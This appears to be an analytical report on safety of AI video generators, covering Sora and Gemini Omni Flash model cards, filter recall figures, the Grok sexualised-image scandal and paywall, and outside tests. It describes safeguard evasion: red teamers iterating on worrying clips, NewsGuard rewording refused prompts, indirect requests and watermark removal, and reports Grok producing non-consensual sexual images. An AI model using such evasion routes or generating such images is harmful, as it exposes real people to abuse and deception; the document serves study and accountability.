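The pause seems to have lasted only weeks. According to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, ByteDance added Seedance 2.0 to the paid version of its video editor CapCut while OpenAI was preparing to close Sora. The model became available there to users in the United States, Japan, parts of Europe and several other regions. CapCut blocked images containing real faces or copyrighted characters, but it was unclear whether those protections covered other companies' products that used the model.

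ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5, which generates clips of up to 30 seconds, on 31 July, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). Chen's *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs* (2026) reports that by 17 August the company had signed a memorandum of understanding with the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big American studios.

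ByteDance did hold back, to its own disadvantage, but each time only after a public complaint. It could have discovered the voice problem before the trial by uploading a colleague's photo. MiniMax then announced H3's open release on the same day ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5, less than six months after ByteDance stopped accepting photos of real people. Someone who runs H3 at home can remove any such restriction. Some rival will therefore probably release a comparable model, as the sceptics say, but they are wrong if they mean every rival will ignore pressure.

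### Reach, and what happens if every company reasons this way

Not everyone will use a model just because they can download it. CapCut reportedly has 736 million monthly users on mobile, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. If one in 100,000 made a sexual video of an acquaintance each month, that would be more than 7,000 videos a month, many by people who would never have installed H3. The same concern applies to Grok, which xAI built into the social network X. A company with a huge audience can therefore prevent a lot of harm by blocking photos of real people, even when an equally capable model is free to download.

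The marginal-risk test can also mislead companies that apply it separately. For example, five equally easy apps might have no filters, and each might have 2,000 users a month who would make one abusive video. If one company blocks photos of people, its 2,000 abusers can move to the other four apps, so it may prevent almost nothing. But if all five companies block them, the 10,000 abusers are left with downloadable models. If 5% of them install one, the companies prevent 9,500 videos. Each company could honestly calculate that its own restraint would be useless, but if all five acted on that calculation, all 10,000 videos would be made.

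Each release also makes the next one easier to justify. The first company to publish a powerful open model adds a lot of risk, but a second can point to the first and claim to add very little. OpenAI could reason similarly about more severe dangers, because its rule allows it to relax safeguards after a rival's release. Kapoor and colleagues allow analysts to compare a release with hypothetical alternatives as well as with the present. A company could therefore ask what would happen if its main rivals also held back, though it would need some reason to believe they would.

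Even if the large companies reached an agreement, they could not recall H3, and an anonymous operator could offer an unfiltered copy through a simple website, so abusers would not need to install anything. The companies' restraint would still protect people from abusers who use whatever is already on their phones, but not from those willing to search for such a site.

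## What companies have published about safety at release

Outsiders learn how well a company's safeguards protect people mainly from the card it publishes with a model. OpenAI published a system card for each version of Sora, and Google published a model card for Gemini Omni Flash. Each of the three cards came out on the day its model opened to the public.

| | What a safety case would need | Sora (9 December 2024) | Sora 2 (30 September 2025) | Gemini Omni Flash at launch (19 May 2026) |
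|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Every serious harm, and who could suffer it | Sexual content, child abuse material, deepfakes, election deception, fraud, copying | Similar, plus risks to teenage users, but nothing on copyright | Deliberate misuse and accidental failure, in general terms; altered speech |
| Test design | Enough detail for a reviewer to judge it | Outside testers, more than 15,000 generations, separate filter tests | Thousands of hostile prompts, run through a model that does not refuse | Four kinds of testing, with no detail on method |
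| Safety figures | Results for each harm and each safeguard | Nudity, election deception, recognising children | Six categories, output filters only | None |
| Threshold for launch | A limit set before testing | None given | None given | None given |
| Outside review | An independent verdict on the whole argument | 20 named testers and one company, with no verdict on the launch | Unnamed outside testers, with no verdict on the launch | No outside organisation mentioned |
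| Remaining risk | An estimate of the harm to expect | Acknowledged, no estimate | Acknowledged, no estimate | Only limits on video quality |
| Date | Before outsiders get access | Launch day | Launch day | Launch day |

### What OpenAI measured for the first Sora

OpenAI described its testers more fully in the first card than in the second. Red teamers in nine countries tested Sora from September 2024 into December, the month it launched, and by OpenAI's count made more than 15,000 generations. Earlier that year, testers had also tried a version without the finished product's safeguards. The acknowledgements name 20 people and the company Scale AI, and state that taking part did not mean endorsing OpenAI's deployment plans. The testers looked for weaknesses, and nothing in the card suggests that OpenAI asked them whether it should launch Sora.

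In their most instructive tactic, testers made a batch of clips, chose the most worrying one and uploaded it as the starting point for the next attempt. By repeating this, they reached prohibited content that they could not get from a single prompt. A filter that judges each request separately is poorly suited to catching this, because no single step looks very different from the one before. Testers also found that people could edit harmless uploads into sexual, violent or deepfake videos. OpenAI strengthened its filters in response but didn't report how often the multi-step tactic worked before or after the change. The 15,000 generations therefore indicate the extent of the testing, but not how often testers got prohibited content.

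The percentages in the card come from separate tests. OpenAI took the prompts from the artists' trial, red teamers and GPT-4, which wrote extra examples of types that rarely came up naturally. For nudity and suggestive content, OpenAI used roughly 200 samples that broke its rules. Input checks stopped 97.25% of them, and the figure at output was 97.59%.

Two hundred samples are too few to estimate the filter's failure rate precisely. A success rate of 97.59% means that about five samples got through, so the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 5.7%, a sevenfold range.

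The two percentages differ by about one sample. OpenAI labelled the second figure "E2E", meaning end to end, so it presumably covers the input and output checks together. If so, the output check caught almost nothing that the input check had missed. If the two checks had failed independently, a second one of similar quality would have caught nearly all of the remaining samples. The test is too small to be conclusive, but it suggests that the same disguises can get past both checks. OpenAI also wrote that it adjusted its thresholds after these findings and moderated uploads of people more strictly, so the released product may have performed better than the published figures.

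#### Recognising children

The most detailed results concern a classifier that predicts whether an image shows someone under 18. OpenAI used it to reject requests to animate photos of children, and to apply stricter rules when a written prompt referred to a child. In a test on 4,974 images, the classifier recognised 1,555 of 1,589 images of realistic children, a recall of 97.86%. It also flagged 36 of 1,370 images of realistic adults as showing children, and flagged 323 of 1,050 images of drawn or animated children, whom OpenAI meant to allow in non-sexual videos.

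OpenAI seems to have swapped two results in its table. By its counts, the classifier labeled 97.37% of realistic adults correctly, but the table gives 99.28% for that group and 97.37% for fictitious adults.

The card also gives the classifier's precision: 80.95% of its flags were correct. But nearly a third of the test images showed realistic children, and the proportion among real uploads could be much lower, which would reduce precision. Suppose people upload 100,000 photos, 1,000 of children and the rest of adults. At the error rates in OpenAI's test, the classifier would catch 979 children and miss 21. It would also flag about 2,600 adults, so only 27% of its flags would be correct. OpenAI acknowledged that age classifiers can underestimate the ages of people from some racial groups, which would make wrongful refusals more common for them, but it did not break its results down by race.

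None of this measures how often someone could get Sora to make child sexual abuse material. Even if the classifier recognised children perfectly, a second filter could still fail to detect that the video was sexual.

OpenAI published one more result, for a filter against deceptive election videos. On about 500 synthetic prompts, the filter had a recall of 98.23% and a precision of 88.80%, so about one flag in nine was wrong. The prompts a language model writes for election hoaxes may be more obvious than real ones. OpenAI also developed tests for self-harm and violence, but the card contains no results from them.

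### How OpenAI scored Sora 2's filters

For Sora 2, OpenAI published less about the testers and more about the results. The testers came from its Red Team Network, a group of outside specialists, but OpenAI did not say how many took part, how long they worked or how many videos they made. It described a clearer way to measure the filters.

Red teamers collected thousands of prompts meant to draw out forbidden videos, and OpenAI sorted the prompts by policy and type of use. It then gave them to a "helpful-only" version of Sora 2, which tries to carry out every request. After grading the resulting videos, OpenAI ran its production filters over the frames, captions and audio transcripts to measure recall, the share of forbidden videos the filters caught. OpenAI also measured how much harmless material passed, which the table below shows as a false-block rate.

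The helpful-only model makes this a better test of the output filters, because OpenAI's ordinary product would have produced no video for many of the prompts. A thousand hostile prompts might have left 40 unsafe clips to scan, too few to tell a good filter from a mediocre one.

| Category | Unsafe videos blocked (recall) | Harmless videos wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity or sexual content, without use of a likeness | 96.04% | 3.80% |
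| Adult nudity or sexual content, with use of a likeness | 98.40% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 3.00% |
| Political persuasion that breaks OpenAI's rules | 95.52% | 1.33% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 0.89% |

OpenAI appears to have set the self-harm filter strictly. It missed only three in every 1,000 unsafe videos but blocked about one in 19 harmless ones, the worst rate of wrongful blocking in the table. The violence filter missed about one in 20 unsafe videos and blocked about one in 33 harmless ones. A charity making a film about recovery would therefore have harmless clips blocked more often than a film-maker shooting a fight scene.

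OpenAI's safeguards did better in both columns on sexual content that used a likeness than on sexual content that did not. A stricter setting alone can't explain the difference, because it would also have blocked more harmless videos. The additional classifiers that OpenAI applied to videos of real people may have worked well, and the test clips in this category may also have been easier to judge.

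#### What the percentages leave open

A weakness of the design is that its figures could mislead anyone who combines them with other safeguards. In the real product, the output filter checks only videos whose prompts have already passed the input filter. For example, if 900 of 1,000 attempts are crude and 100 are cleverly disguised, an output filter that catches every crude attempt and 84 of the disguised ones has a recall of 98.40%. If an input filter first stops all the crude attempts and none of the disguised ones, the output filter's recall on the remaining attempts falls to 84%, and the same 16 videos still get through.

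In its system card, OpenAI pooled its results across types of use, so readers can't tell whether the filters did as well on videos made from a person's registered likeness as on videos made from a written description. That distinction became more important when OpenAI later accepted photos of family and friends. Red teamers had tried prohibited uploads before launch, but OpenAI did not report the results of those attempts separately.

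The card also does not state how many videos were in each category, or who or what graded them. Each missed video counts equally in the Sora 2 table, so missing a mildly suggestive clip lowers recall by as much as missing an explicit one.

Sora 2's 98.40%, compared with the first Sora's 97.59%, is very weak evidence that the filters improved, because the two tests used different prompts, definitions and safeguards. The same comparison for sexual content without a likeness would suggest that the filters got worse.

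### Harms without a figure

Of the six harms that recur in arguments over release, the Sora 2 system card measures only non-consensual intimate imagery fairly directly. Even for that harm, OpenAI counted sexual content that used a person's likeness, whether or not the person might have consented.

OpenAI described its scanning for child sexual abuse material and referred readers to the first Sora's system card for details. The figures in that card come from tests of an age classifier almost ten months earlier, before Sora 2 existed. They might still hold, particularly if the classifier examines uploaded photos the same way, but a reviewer would want evidence that it also recognises children in Sora 2's more realistic output.

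OpenAI said it had classifiers to stop videos of real people that could be used for fraud, but gave no score for them. The card has no separate category for false news footage. The closest result is for political persuasion, but a fake video of a train crash or a bank run need not promote a candidate or cause. OpenAI relied partly on watermarks and metadata to cover deception that its classifiers could not easily detect, and the card has no figures for how often these survive cropping, screen recording or reposting.

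There is also no published failure rate for the block on videos of public figures, though this would have been among the easiest numbers to produce. A tester could request videos of 1,000 famous people, first by name and then by description, and count how many show a recognisable likeness.

The second card does not mention the copying of protected characters and films. In the first, OpenAI had listed a ban on content that violates intellectual property, a filter for spotting other people's material and a system that rewrote prompts naming living artists. The second card also omits Sora 2's opt-out policy on copyright, which OpenAI may have regarded as a legal and commercial question rather than a safety one.

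OpenAI restricted the first Sora to adults but opened Sora 2 to teenagers, with stricter rules for users it believed might be under 18. It did not publish how many teenagers it correctly identified, and it listed age prediction among the features it was still investing in.

### What Google published for Gemini Omni Flash

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) is about four pages long and includes no safety results. It lists four kinds of testing. Staff and automated systems evaluated the model during and after training. Specialist teams from outside the group that built it tried to make it break Google's rules, and automated red teaming did the same on a larger scale. Google also held ethics and safety reviews before release. The card does not give the number of tests, the harms they covered, the failures they found or the changes that followed.

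The account of safeguards is just as general. Google filtered the training videos for safety and other criteria, and added "advanced production filters" and the SynthID watermark to the finished product. It also lists varied captions for the training data as a safety measure, because they help the model depict a wide range of concepts. That could reduce stereotyped or badly misjudged output, but would do little to stop someone making a sexual video of a former partner. The section on known limitations covers inconsistent edits, complex motion and misspelt text, but doesn't mention any known ways around the filters.

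Google's one specific safety decision was to hold back speech editing. Google discusses this more candidly than anything else in the card, and its note is the only place where a reader can connect a danger to a release decision.

Google also left out quality results, which people can easily confuse with the missing safety results. It postponed its evaluations of how well Omni Flash performed tasks such as turning text or images into video with sound and editing existing footage until it opened the API to developers. Developers deciding whether to pay for the model therefore had a rough date for the quality results, and the API preview arrived six weeks later. Google set no date for publishing safety results and did not write that it intended to publish them.

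#### Google's other cards

Google had a format for reporting safety results and used it for other models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), which covers a general-purpose model and came out in the same month, includes information on "safety performance", according to its introduction. The equivalent sentence in the Omni Flash card offers only overviews of limitations and the approach to mitigation. The introduction to the *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) also mentions safety performance, so the reason can't simply be that Omni makes media instead of text. The card for a later general-purpose model, *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, has a section for the results of some internal safety evaluations.

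That last card also refers readers to the Gemini 3.7 Flash card for Google's safety policies and evaluation methods, much as OpenAI's Sora 2 card referred readers to the first Sora card. Reusing text saves work and is harmless if little has changed, but readers then have to decide for themselves whether an old test still applies to a new model. In a safety case, the developer would have to defend that judgement.

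Google has since revised its video cards. Google DeepMind's index dates the latest version of the Omni Flash card to 27 August 2026 and the Omni 1.2 Flash card to 5 November, the day Google announced that model in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026). The index doesn't show what changed in each card. Agentpedia, a website for developers, reported that the August version also covered Omni 1.1 Flash, which Google announced on 27 August. Agentpedia still described the card as having no evaluation scores, though it may have been relying on the launch version.

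Google's product page shows what the company chose to tell ordinary users after the Omni 1.1 update. It describes new features, such as quick drafts in 360p, and Google DeepMind claims there that the model delivers "exceptional results" in editing and three kinds of generation. On safety, the page lists the same four kinds of testing as the May card and, like the card, gives no figures.

### What would have counted as failing

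OpenAI's cards use "threshold" to mean the classifier score above which OpenAI blocks a video. A launch threshold would be a limit on the whole system, such as a rule that OpenAI will not open Sora 2 to the public if its filters miss more than 2% of sexual videos using a likeness. The tested filters missed 1.60%, which would have met that limit. Their miss rate for violence was 4.90%, so if the same limit applied, OpenAI would have had to improve the filter or explain why violence deserved a looser rule.

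OpenAI may have had limits like these internally. Without seeing them, outsiders cannot tell whether 95.10% was well above the minimum, barely above it, or simply the figure OpenAI had at launch. Every recall figure in the table could have been ten points lower without requiring changes to the rest of the card.

The tests influenced the products. OpenAI tuned its filters for both versions of Sora, and Google wrote that its evaluations helped to "inform decision-making". These are good reasons to test, but they concern improving a model that the company intended to release. It is unclear whether any result could have persuaded either company to delay the release.

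### Why the cards might be so short

None of the three cards explains why results are missing. The companies may have left them out because detail would help abusers, but an abuser could learn from an overall percentage only that repeated attempts may succeed. After building further defences, OpenAI named the settings that had weakened the first Sora's protection against sexual content. Google could have described a weakness in the same way once it had fixed it.

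Companies have a better excuse for not publishing figures on child sexual abuse material, because the law restricts them from generating such videos to see how many their filters catch. OpenAI noted that its red teaming in this area had to comply with legal restrictions. A company could still use lawful images to measure separately how well one classifier recognises children and another recognises nudity among adults. OpenAI published the child-recognition figures for Sora, so at least some evidence is possible.

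A lack of time may also explain some gaps. OpenAI's red teamers were still testing Sora the month it launched, and a company that finishes its tests days before release has little time to write them up. But a six-row table takes little time to produce once the results exist. Google also says it may update its cards with new evaluations, so it could have published provisional figures in May and corrected them later.

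Companies might also want to keep internal reviews private so that staff can criticise a product frankly. That concern is reasonable for minutes and emails, but it doesn't apply to the standard the reviewers used, the job title of the person who made the decision, or whether anyone recommended a delay.

Perhaps the strongest reason for withholding test results, though companies are unlikely to say so in a card, is that publishing them invites criticism. When OpenAI published a recall of 95.10%, critics could point out that its filters missed about one violent video in 20. They could not make a similar calculation for Google's Omni Flash, even if its filters were worse. A company that writes its own test can also raise its score by making the test easier. If a filter catches 90% of 1,000 difficult cases, adding 1,000 simple ones that it always catches raises its recall to 95% without improving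 the filter. As long as each company chooses its own test and decides whether to publish the result, the company that uses the hardest test and reports the most is likely to look the least safe.

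## Whether charging for access reduces misuse

None of the cards that OpenAI and Google published for their video generators compares misuse by subscribers with misuse by free users, though both companies have opened new models to subscribers first. A subscription might still work as a safeguard, even if a company charges only to make money. The closest thing to a test came in January 2026, when xAI put part of Grok's image generator behind a paywall during a scandal over sexual images.

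### How payment might help, and how it might fail

Charging for access may deter someone from making a sexual video of a colleague, because the police could trace him through his payment card. Nolan (2026) noted in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*, an article for Fortune, that subscribers with card details on file are in theory easier to identify. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert she interviewed, was unconvinced because people can easily give false details and use temporary payment methods. Tracing also begins only after someone has made the image, and the victim then has to find it, report it and persuade the police to act. Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, accepted that charging might improve traceability, but said this was little comfort while conviction rates for intimate image abuse remained so low.

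A price could also discourage repeated attempts, but only if users pay for each one. A five-second clip costs 35 cents at the developer price of Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash. If a filter caught 98.40% of attempts, as OpenAI's did in its Sora 2 tests, and each try were independent, an abuser would need about 62 tries on average to get one clip through. That would cost about $22 if the company charged for blocked clips. Users who pay a monthly subscription can keep trying at no extra cost until they reach a limit. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whom users targeted through Grok, was paying X $8 a month for her own subscription, an amount that anyone determined to humiliate a particular woman could probably afford.

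Charging reduces the number of users, and a company can watch a few million people more closely than hundreds of millions. About 4.4 million of X's 550 million users, or 0.8%, paid for X Premium, according to figures in Social Media Today. Fortune (2026) reported that 1.6% of Grok's 117 million users had signed up for Grok's own paid plans.

But subscribers may be the heaviest users. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit, reports that verified accounts made 22% of Grok's images on X before the paywall. X includes verification in its subscriptions, so this roughly measures paying users' share. The figures suggest that a paywall could exclude more than 99% of X's users while removing only about 78% of the images that someone would have to check, though they come from different months and some verified accounts may not pay.

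Payment also offers some check on age, although a teenager can borrow a parent's card or use a prepaid one. Even a perfect age check would not stop adults from making sexualised images of children, because it covers only the person making the image. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, AI Forensics' first report on the scandal, describes teenagers, most of them girls, who posted pictures of themselves and made innocent requests, such as asking to be shown as a ballerina. Men then replied to the same posts asking for sexualised versions, which Grok produced.

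People may also behave better if they have paid for an account they could lose. A banned user who opened four more accounts at $8 each would spend $32, and would need new cards if the company blocked the old one. The expense and trouble would stop some casual abusers if the company punished the right people. St. Clair told Fortune that X removed her paid status, without notice or a refund, after she spoke out about the images. She also said that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified, so at least some abusers had been willing to pay before they had to.

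When abusers pay for access, the company earns money from them. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* presented the Grok paywall as a way to push people into subscribing, and St. Clair called it "a money grab". Neither gave figures for how many people subscribed to keep making sexual images, so the size of this incentive is unknown. But sexual content was part of what xAI sold. Grok had a "Spicy" mode for adult material, and Musk said in March 2026 that Grok Imagine allowed anything an R-rated film could show, according to PC Gamer. When SpaceX, which by then owned Grok, filed to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that such modes could lead to lawsuits and a backlash from advertisers. Executives therefore had financial reasons both to keep the sexual content and to restrict it.

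### What happened at X

Image generation and editing were free on X at first, with daily limits, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). A user could reply to a stranger's post, tag Grok and ask it to alter the photo, and the result appeared publicly under the original post. This made it very easy to edit a photo of someone who had never used Grok. Of the 50,000 posts mentioning Grok that Bouchaud collected, 95.3% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were under someone else's post. Only about a quarter of these posts requested images, and many of the others asked ordinary questions.

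On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok's public account had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days, and it posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

Grok generated about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour over one 24-hour period, according to a count by the researcher Genevieve Oh reported in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The five other leading websites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 an hour, Nolan reported. Tools for undressing people already existed, so much of the difference is probably due to Grok's huge audience and ease of use. A paywall could in principle have reduced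 both its audience and its ease of use.

Between 8 and 9 January, X introduced a paywall for users who tagged Grok to generate or edit images. Non-subscribers received a message that only paying subscribers could do so, with a link to subscribe. But every user could still press an "edit image" button on photos uploaded to X, as Gold reported, and Grok's app and website still made images and videos for free. The British prime minister's spokesperson said the change merely turned a feature that "allows the creation of unlawful images into a premium service".

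In mid-January X announced that nobody, including subscribers, could use Grok's public account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that requests for bikinis mostly failed after that, though Grok still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. This restriction did not cover the app or website either. AI Forensics reported that people were using them to make far more explicit material than appeared on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. The Internet Watch Foundation, which identifies child sexual abuse material, found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator.

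Nine reporters then tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They gave it fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, often warning that the person had not consented. According to the Irish Examiner's report of the results, *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok usually produced the images, while OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests. OpenAI, Google and Meta blocked these requests without a paywall, through the way they had built and filtered their chatbots.

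In June, Wired found that Grok was still hosting highly sexualised AI depictions of prominent women made without their consent, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). xAI then removed the links Wired had found. Five months of promises and restrictions had not cleared such images from Grok, but the finding does not establish when people made them or whether those people were subscribers.

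### What the counts can show

Researchers and reporters measured Grok's output several times on either side of the paywall, but they looked at different things.

| Who measured | What they examined | Dates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images from the public account, made by 8,500 users | 25 December–1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit | Random sample of 20,000 images from the public account | 29 December–8 January | 65% sexualised |
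| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images from the public account | 1–7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women |
| AI Forensics | Images from the public account | 13–14 January | Under 10% showed people in minimal attire |
| Reuters | 55 prompts written by reporters for the chatbot | 14–16 January | 45 produced sexualised images |
| Reuters | 43 further prompts | 27–28 January | 29 produced sexualised images |

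The first three results differ partly because of their definitions. Conger and colleagues at the Times counted only women, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate included men and children and treated swimwear as revealing. All three studies used AI models to sort the images, and Bouchaud and the Times also checked some manually. None could establish from the pictures alone whether the people shown had consented. The Center's total could therefore include a man who asked Grok to put him in swimming trunks as well as a woman whom a stranger had used Grok to undress.

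Some estimates also rest on small numbers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000. It scaled up to a total of 4.6 million images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age would add to the uncertainty.

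Conger and colleagues reported that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images, but gave no figure. If verified users kept making images at the same rate and everyone else stopped, the account's output would have fallen from about 489,000 images a day to 108,000, still three times the daily average before Musk's post. The real fall could have been larger, because interest may have been fading and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok a few days later. It could also have been smaller if people subscribed to get around the limit.

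The drop in revealing images, from about half to under 10%, is probably not better evidence that the paywall worked. Charging changes who can make images, so it would lower the share of revealing ones only if subscribers asked for them much less often than free users did. For the paywall to explain the whole drop, about 61% of free users' images would have had to be revealing, compared with 10% of subscribers'. That is possible but hard to reconcile with St. Clair's account of verified users targeting her. AI Forensics thought the drop suggested that X had added safeguards. X announced its ban on revealing images at about the same time as these measurements, and it may have tightened its filters before the announcement.

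Reuters' success rate also fell, from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts the drop could easily be chance. The reporters tested what Grok would do when asked, so their results cannot show how often ordinary users asked. They also tested the chatbot rather than the public account that the paywall covered, and did not request full nudity or explicit sex acts.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that it doesn't show what free users did next, since counts of public posts would miss anyone who moved to the app. On 2 February, xAI announced that Grok Imagine had made 1.245 billion videos in the previous 30 days (quoted in Social Media Today, 2026). That is about 41.5 million a day, or 85 times the number of images the public account posted daily during the surge. Even if only a tiny proportion were abusive, the abusive videos could outnumber the images that X stopped.

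Evidence from another case suggests that some abusers do move. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines three forums after the website MrDeepfakes closed in 2025, shortly after it became clear that an American law against such imagery would pass. It compares sections for sexual deepfakes with sections for other pornography and finds that people shared and requested more deepfakes on all three forums, some of which also gained new contributors. Deepfakes could have increased on these forums even if the total fell, and the researchers could not separate the effect of the closure from that of the law. But moving to another forum takes more effort than opening Grok's own app.

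Charging for access probably reduced the number of sexual images that strangers could see under women's posts on X. This helped those women somewhat, since public humiliation was much of the harm. The evidence does not show that fewer people made sexual images with Grok overall.

### How long subscribers go first

xAI started charging after the abuse had become a scandal. A company that charges from the start could use the paid period to find problems before free users arrive, but these periods vary a lot. Google gave subscribers to Gemini Omni Flash a head start of at most a few days, whereas OpenAI was still extending the first Sora to subscribers in new countries 81 days after launch.

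A company can measure the kinds of abuse it already knows how to recognise in as little as a few days. If one in 1,000 videos were abusive, a random sample of 20,000 would contain about 20 abusive ones. At the rate xAI announced, Grok Imagine makes 20,000 videos in less than a minute, so reviewing them would take most of the time.

Fixing the problem can take longer. xAI took nine days after Musk's post to introduce a partial paywall and about two weeks to ban revealing images of real people on X. Grok posted the images in public and outside researchers counted them, which gave xAI more help than most companies would get. AI Forensics published its first analysis on 5 January, four days before the paywall. ByteDance suspended Seedance 2.0's photo-to-voice feature within three days of opening the trial. A gap of days may therefore be long enough to fix an obvious flaw that executives want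 fixed, but not to address abuse that victims discover months later.

The company may also draw the wrong conclusion from subscribers' behavior. If few subscribers misuse a model, the filters may be working, or the people most likely to misuse it may be waiting for the free version. High misuse among subscribers would be easier to interpret, since it would be a good reason to delay the free tier regardless of how free users might behave.

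### Figures that would settle it

The most useful measurement would be the number of abusive clips per 1,000 generations, reported separately for free users, each paid plan and API customers. The company would need to use the same definition of abuse throughout and measure it for several weeks before and after each time it widened access. It would also have to report when it changed its filters, because otherwise nobody could separate the effect of the filters from the effect of charging. AI Forensics reported how many images verified users made, but its brief does not show how many of those were sexualised. xAI's announcement of 1.245 billion videos did not include how many were abusive.

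Outsiders would struggle to collect these figures. Marsh wrote in *Sexualized images on X* that X had blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into AI-generated sexual images on the platform. Researchers also cannot see what people make privately in an app, or which users the filters refused.

Companies should publish the total number of abusive clips as well as the rate. Suppose free users make 10 million clips a month, of which 2 in 1,000 are abusive, and subscribers make 2 million, of which 3 in 1,000 are abusive. If no free users subscribed, a paywall would reduce the total from 26,000 abusive clips to 6,000, even though subscribers have the higher rate. If the free users who made a quarter of that group's abusive clips subscribed and kept making them, the total would be 11,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 2 and 3 in 1,000, reviewers would need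 to check about 39,000 randomly chosen clips from each group, roughly twice the sample that the Center for Countering Digital Hate used for Grok.

A company could get a clearer answer by running an experiment when it opens a free tier. It would give free access to a random sample of the people waiting, ask the rest to pay, and apply the same filters to both groups. It would then compare abusive clips per 1,000 people offered access, rather than per 1,000 users, because many of those asked to pay would never join. The comparison would miss abuse by people who went to a rival's model instead. The experiment would also expose more people to harm if free users misused the model more, so the company should keep the groups small and decide beforehand what result would end the experiment.

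## Whether tests before release predict misuse after it

A company could learn how people misuse its video generator by experimenting with a free tier, but only after the misuse had begun. A safety case is of little use unless tests before release roughly predict that misuse, and a company releasing in stages also needs tests to judge whether its first stage is safe enough. Sora 2 is the best check on such predictions, because OpenAI published test results on launch day and, over the next few weeks, outsiders reported what they found.

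### How a good score can coexist with a lot of misuse

Recall depends on the mix of requests in the test, and the public's requests may be harder to catch than the test's. A filter that catches 99% of crude requests and 60% of subtle ones has a recall of 95.1% if nine-tenths of the requests are crude, but only 63.9% if nine-tenths are subtle.

The company chooses the mix of test prompts before it knows what users will request, and users then change their requests. Sora's users shared ways around its restrictions, according to RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025), so one person's discovery could spread quickly.

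Testers can also miss dangers that appear only when features work together. ByteDance had to suspend Seedance 2.0's ability to recreate a person's voice from a photo. Separate tests of pictures and sound could have missed this problem. A product with ten features has 45 possible pairs and 120 groups of three, so nobody will test them all thoroughly.

Some harm comes from how a video is presented rather than what it shows. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) describes an ad that Andrew Cuomo released in October 2025 for his New York election campaign, in which AI showed him operating a subway and washing windows high above the ground. If an opponent had published the same footage as real, it could have misled voters, but a filter that checks only the frames could not have distinguished the two uses.

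### What OpenAI tested and what happened

| Harm | In the Sora 2 system card | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| False news footage | Deception named in general; only political persuasion scored | Sora 2 made videos for 16 of 20 false claims |
| Videos of dead public figures | The dead not mentioned; a block on public figures promised but not scored | OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after 16 days |
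| Removal of the watermark | Not named or tested | A free tool removed it in about four minutes |
| Hateful videos | Named and tested, with 96.82% recall | A civil rights group documented racism, homophobia and misogyny |
| Copyrighted characters | Not named or tested | A fascist SpongeBob was in the app within about a week |

#### False news

NewsGuard, a company that keeps a database of false claims spreading online, ran the most systematic of these outside tests. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora*, reported that two analysts did the testing on 14 October, two weeks after launch. The analysts took the 20 most recent claims from the database, leaving out six about named public officials because OpenAI said it blocked public figures. They entered each claim in the app and, if Sora refused, reworded it up to twice.

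Sora made videos for 11 claims on the first attempt and 16 in total after further attempts. The 16 included all five claims that came from Russian influence operations, and a hoax in which a Coca-Cola spokesperson announced that the company, which was not a Super Bowl sponsor, was ending its sponsorship of the event.

Twenty claims is a small sample, so even if they were a random selection of false news, the true success rate could be from about 56% to 94%. If NewsGuard had included the six claims about officials and Sora had blocked them all, the rate would have been 62%.

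The closest figure that OpenAI published measured something different from these rates. It was a recall of 95.52% for political persuasion that broke OpenAI's rules, which would have let about one claim in 20 through at the first attempt. Any of these rates looks hard to reconcile with that, but a fake Coca-Cola announcement is not political persuasion, and a fake news report about election fraud may not have met OpenAI's definition either. An OpenAI spokesperson told NewsGuard that the company prohibited misleading people through impersonation, scams or fraud, so it had a rule against at least some of these videos. It had published no test of how well its filters enforced that rule.

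NewsGuard's own test would also have been an imperfect guide to real misuse. In the test, Sora refused to make a video of the National Guard pepper-spraying left-leaning protesters. Yet NewsGuard found three Sora videos, with millions of views, that people had shared as evidence that police pepper-sprayed Antifa protesters in early October. OpenAI may have tightened its filters before the test, or the people who made those videos may have worded their requests differently.

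The reverse also happened. On 10 October, an indirect request produced videos of someone resembling Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, but NewsGuard could not repeat this on 15 or 16 October. A test result may be out of date within a week, whether the request succeeded or failed.

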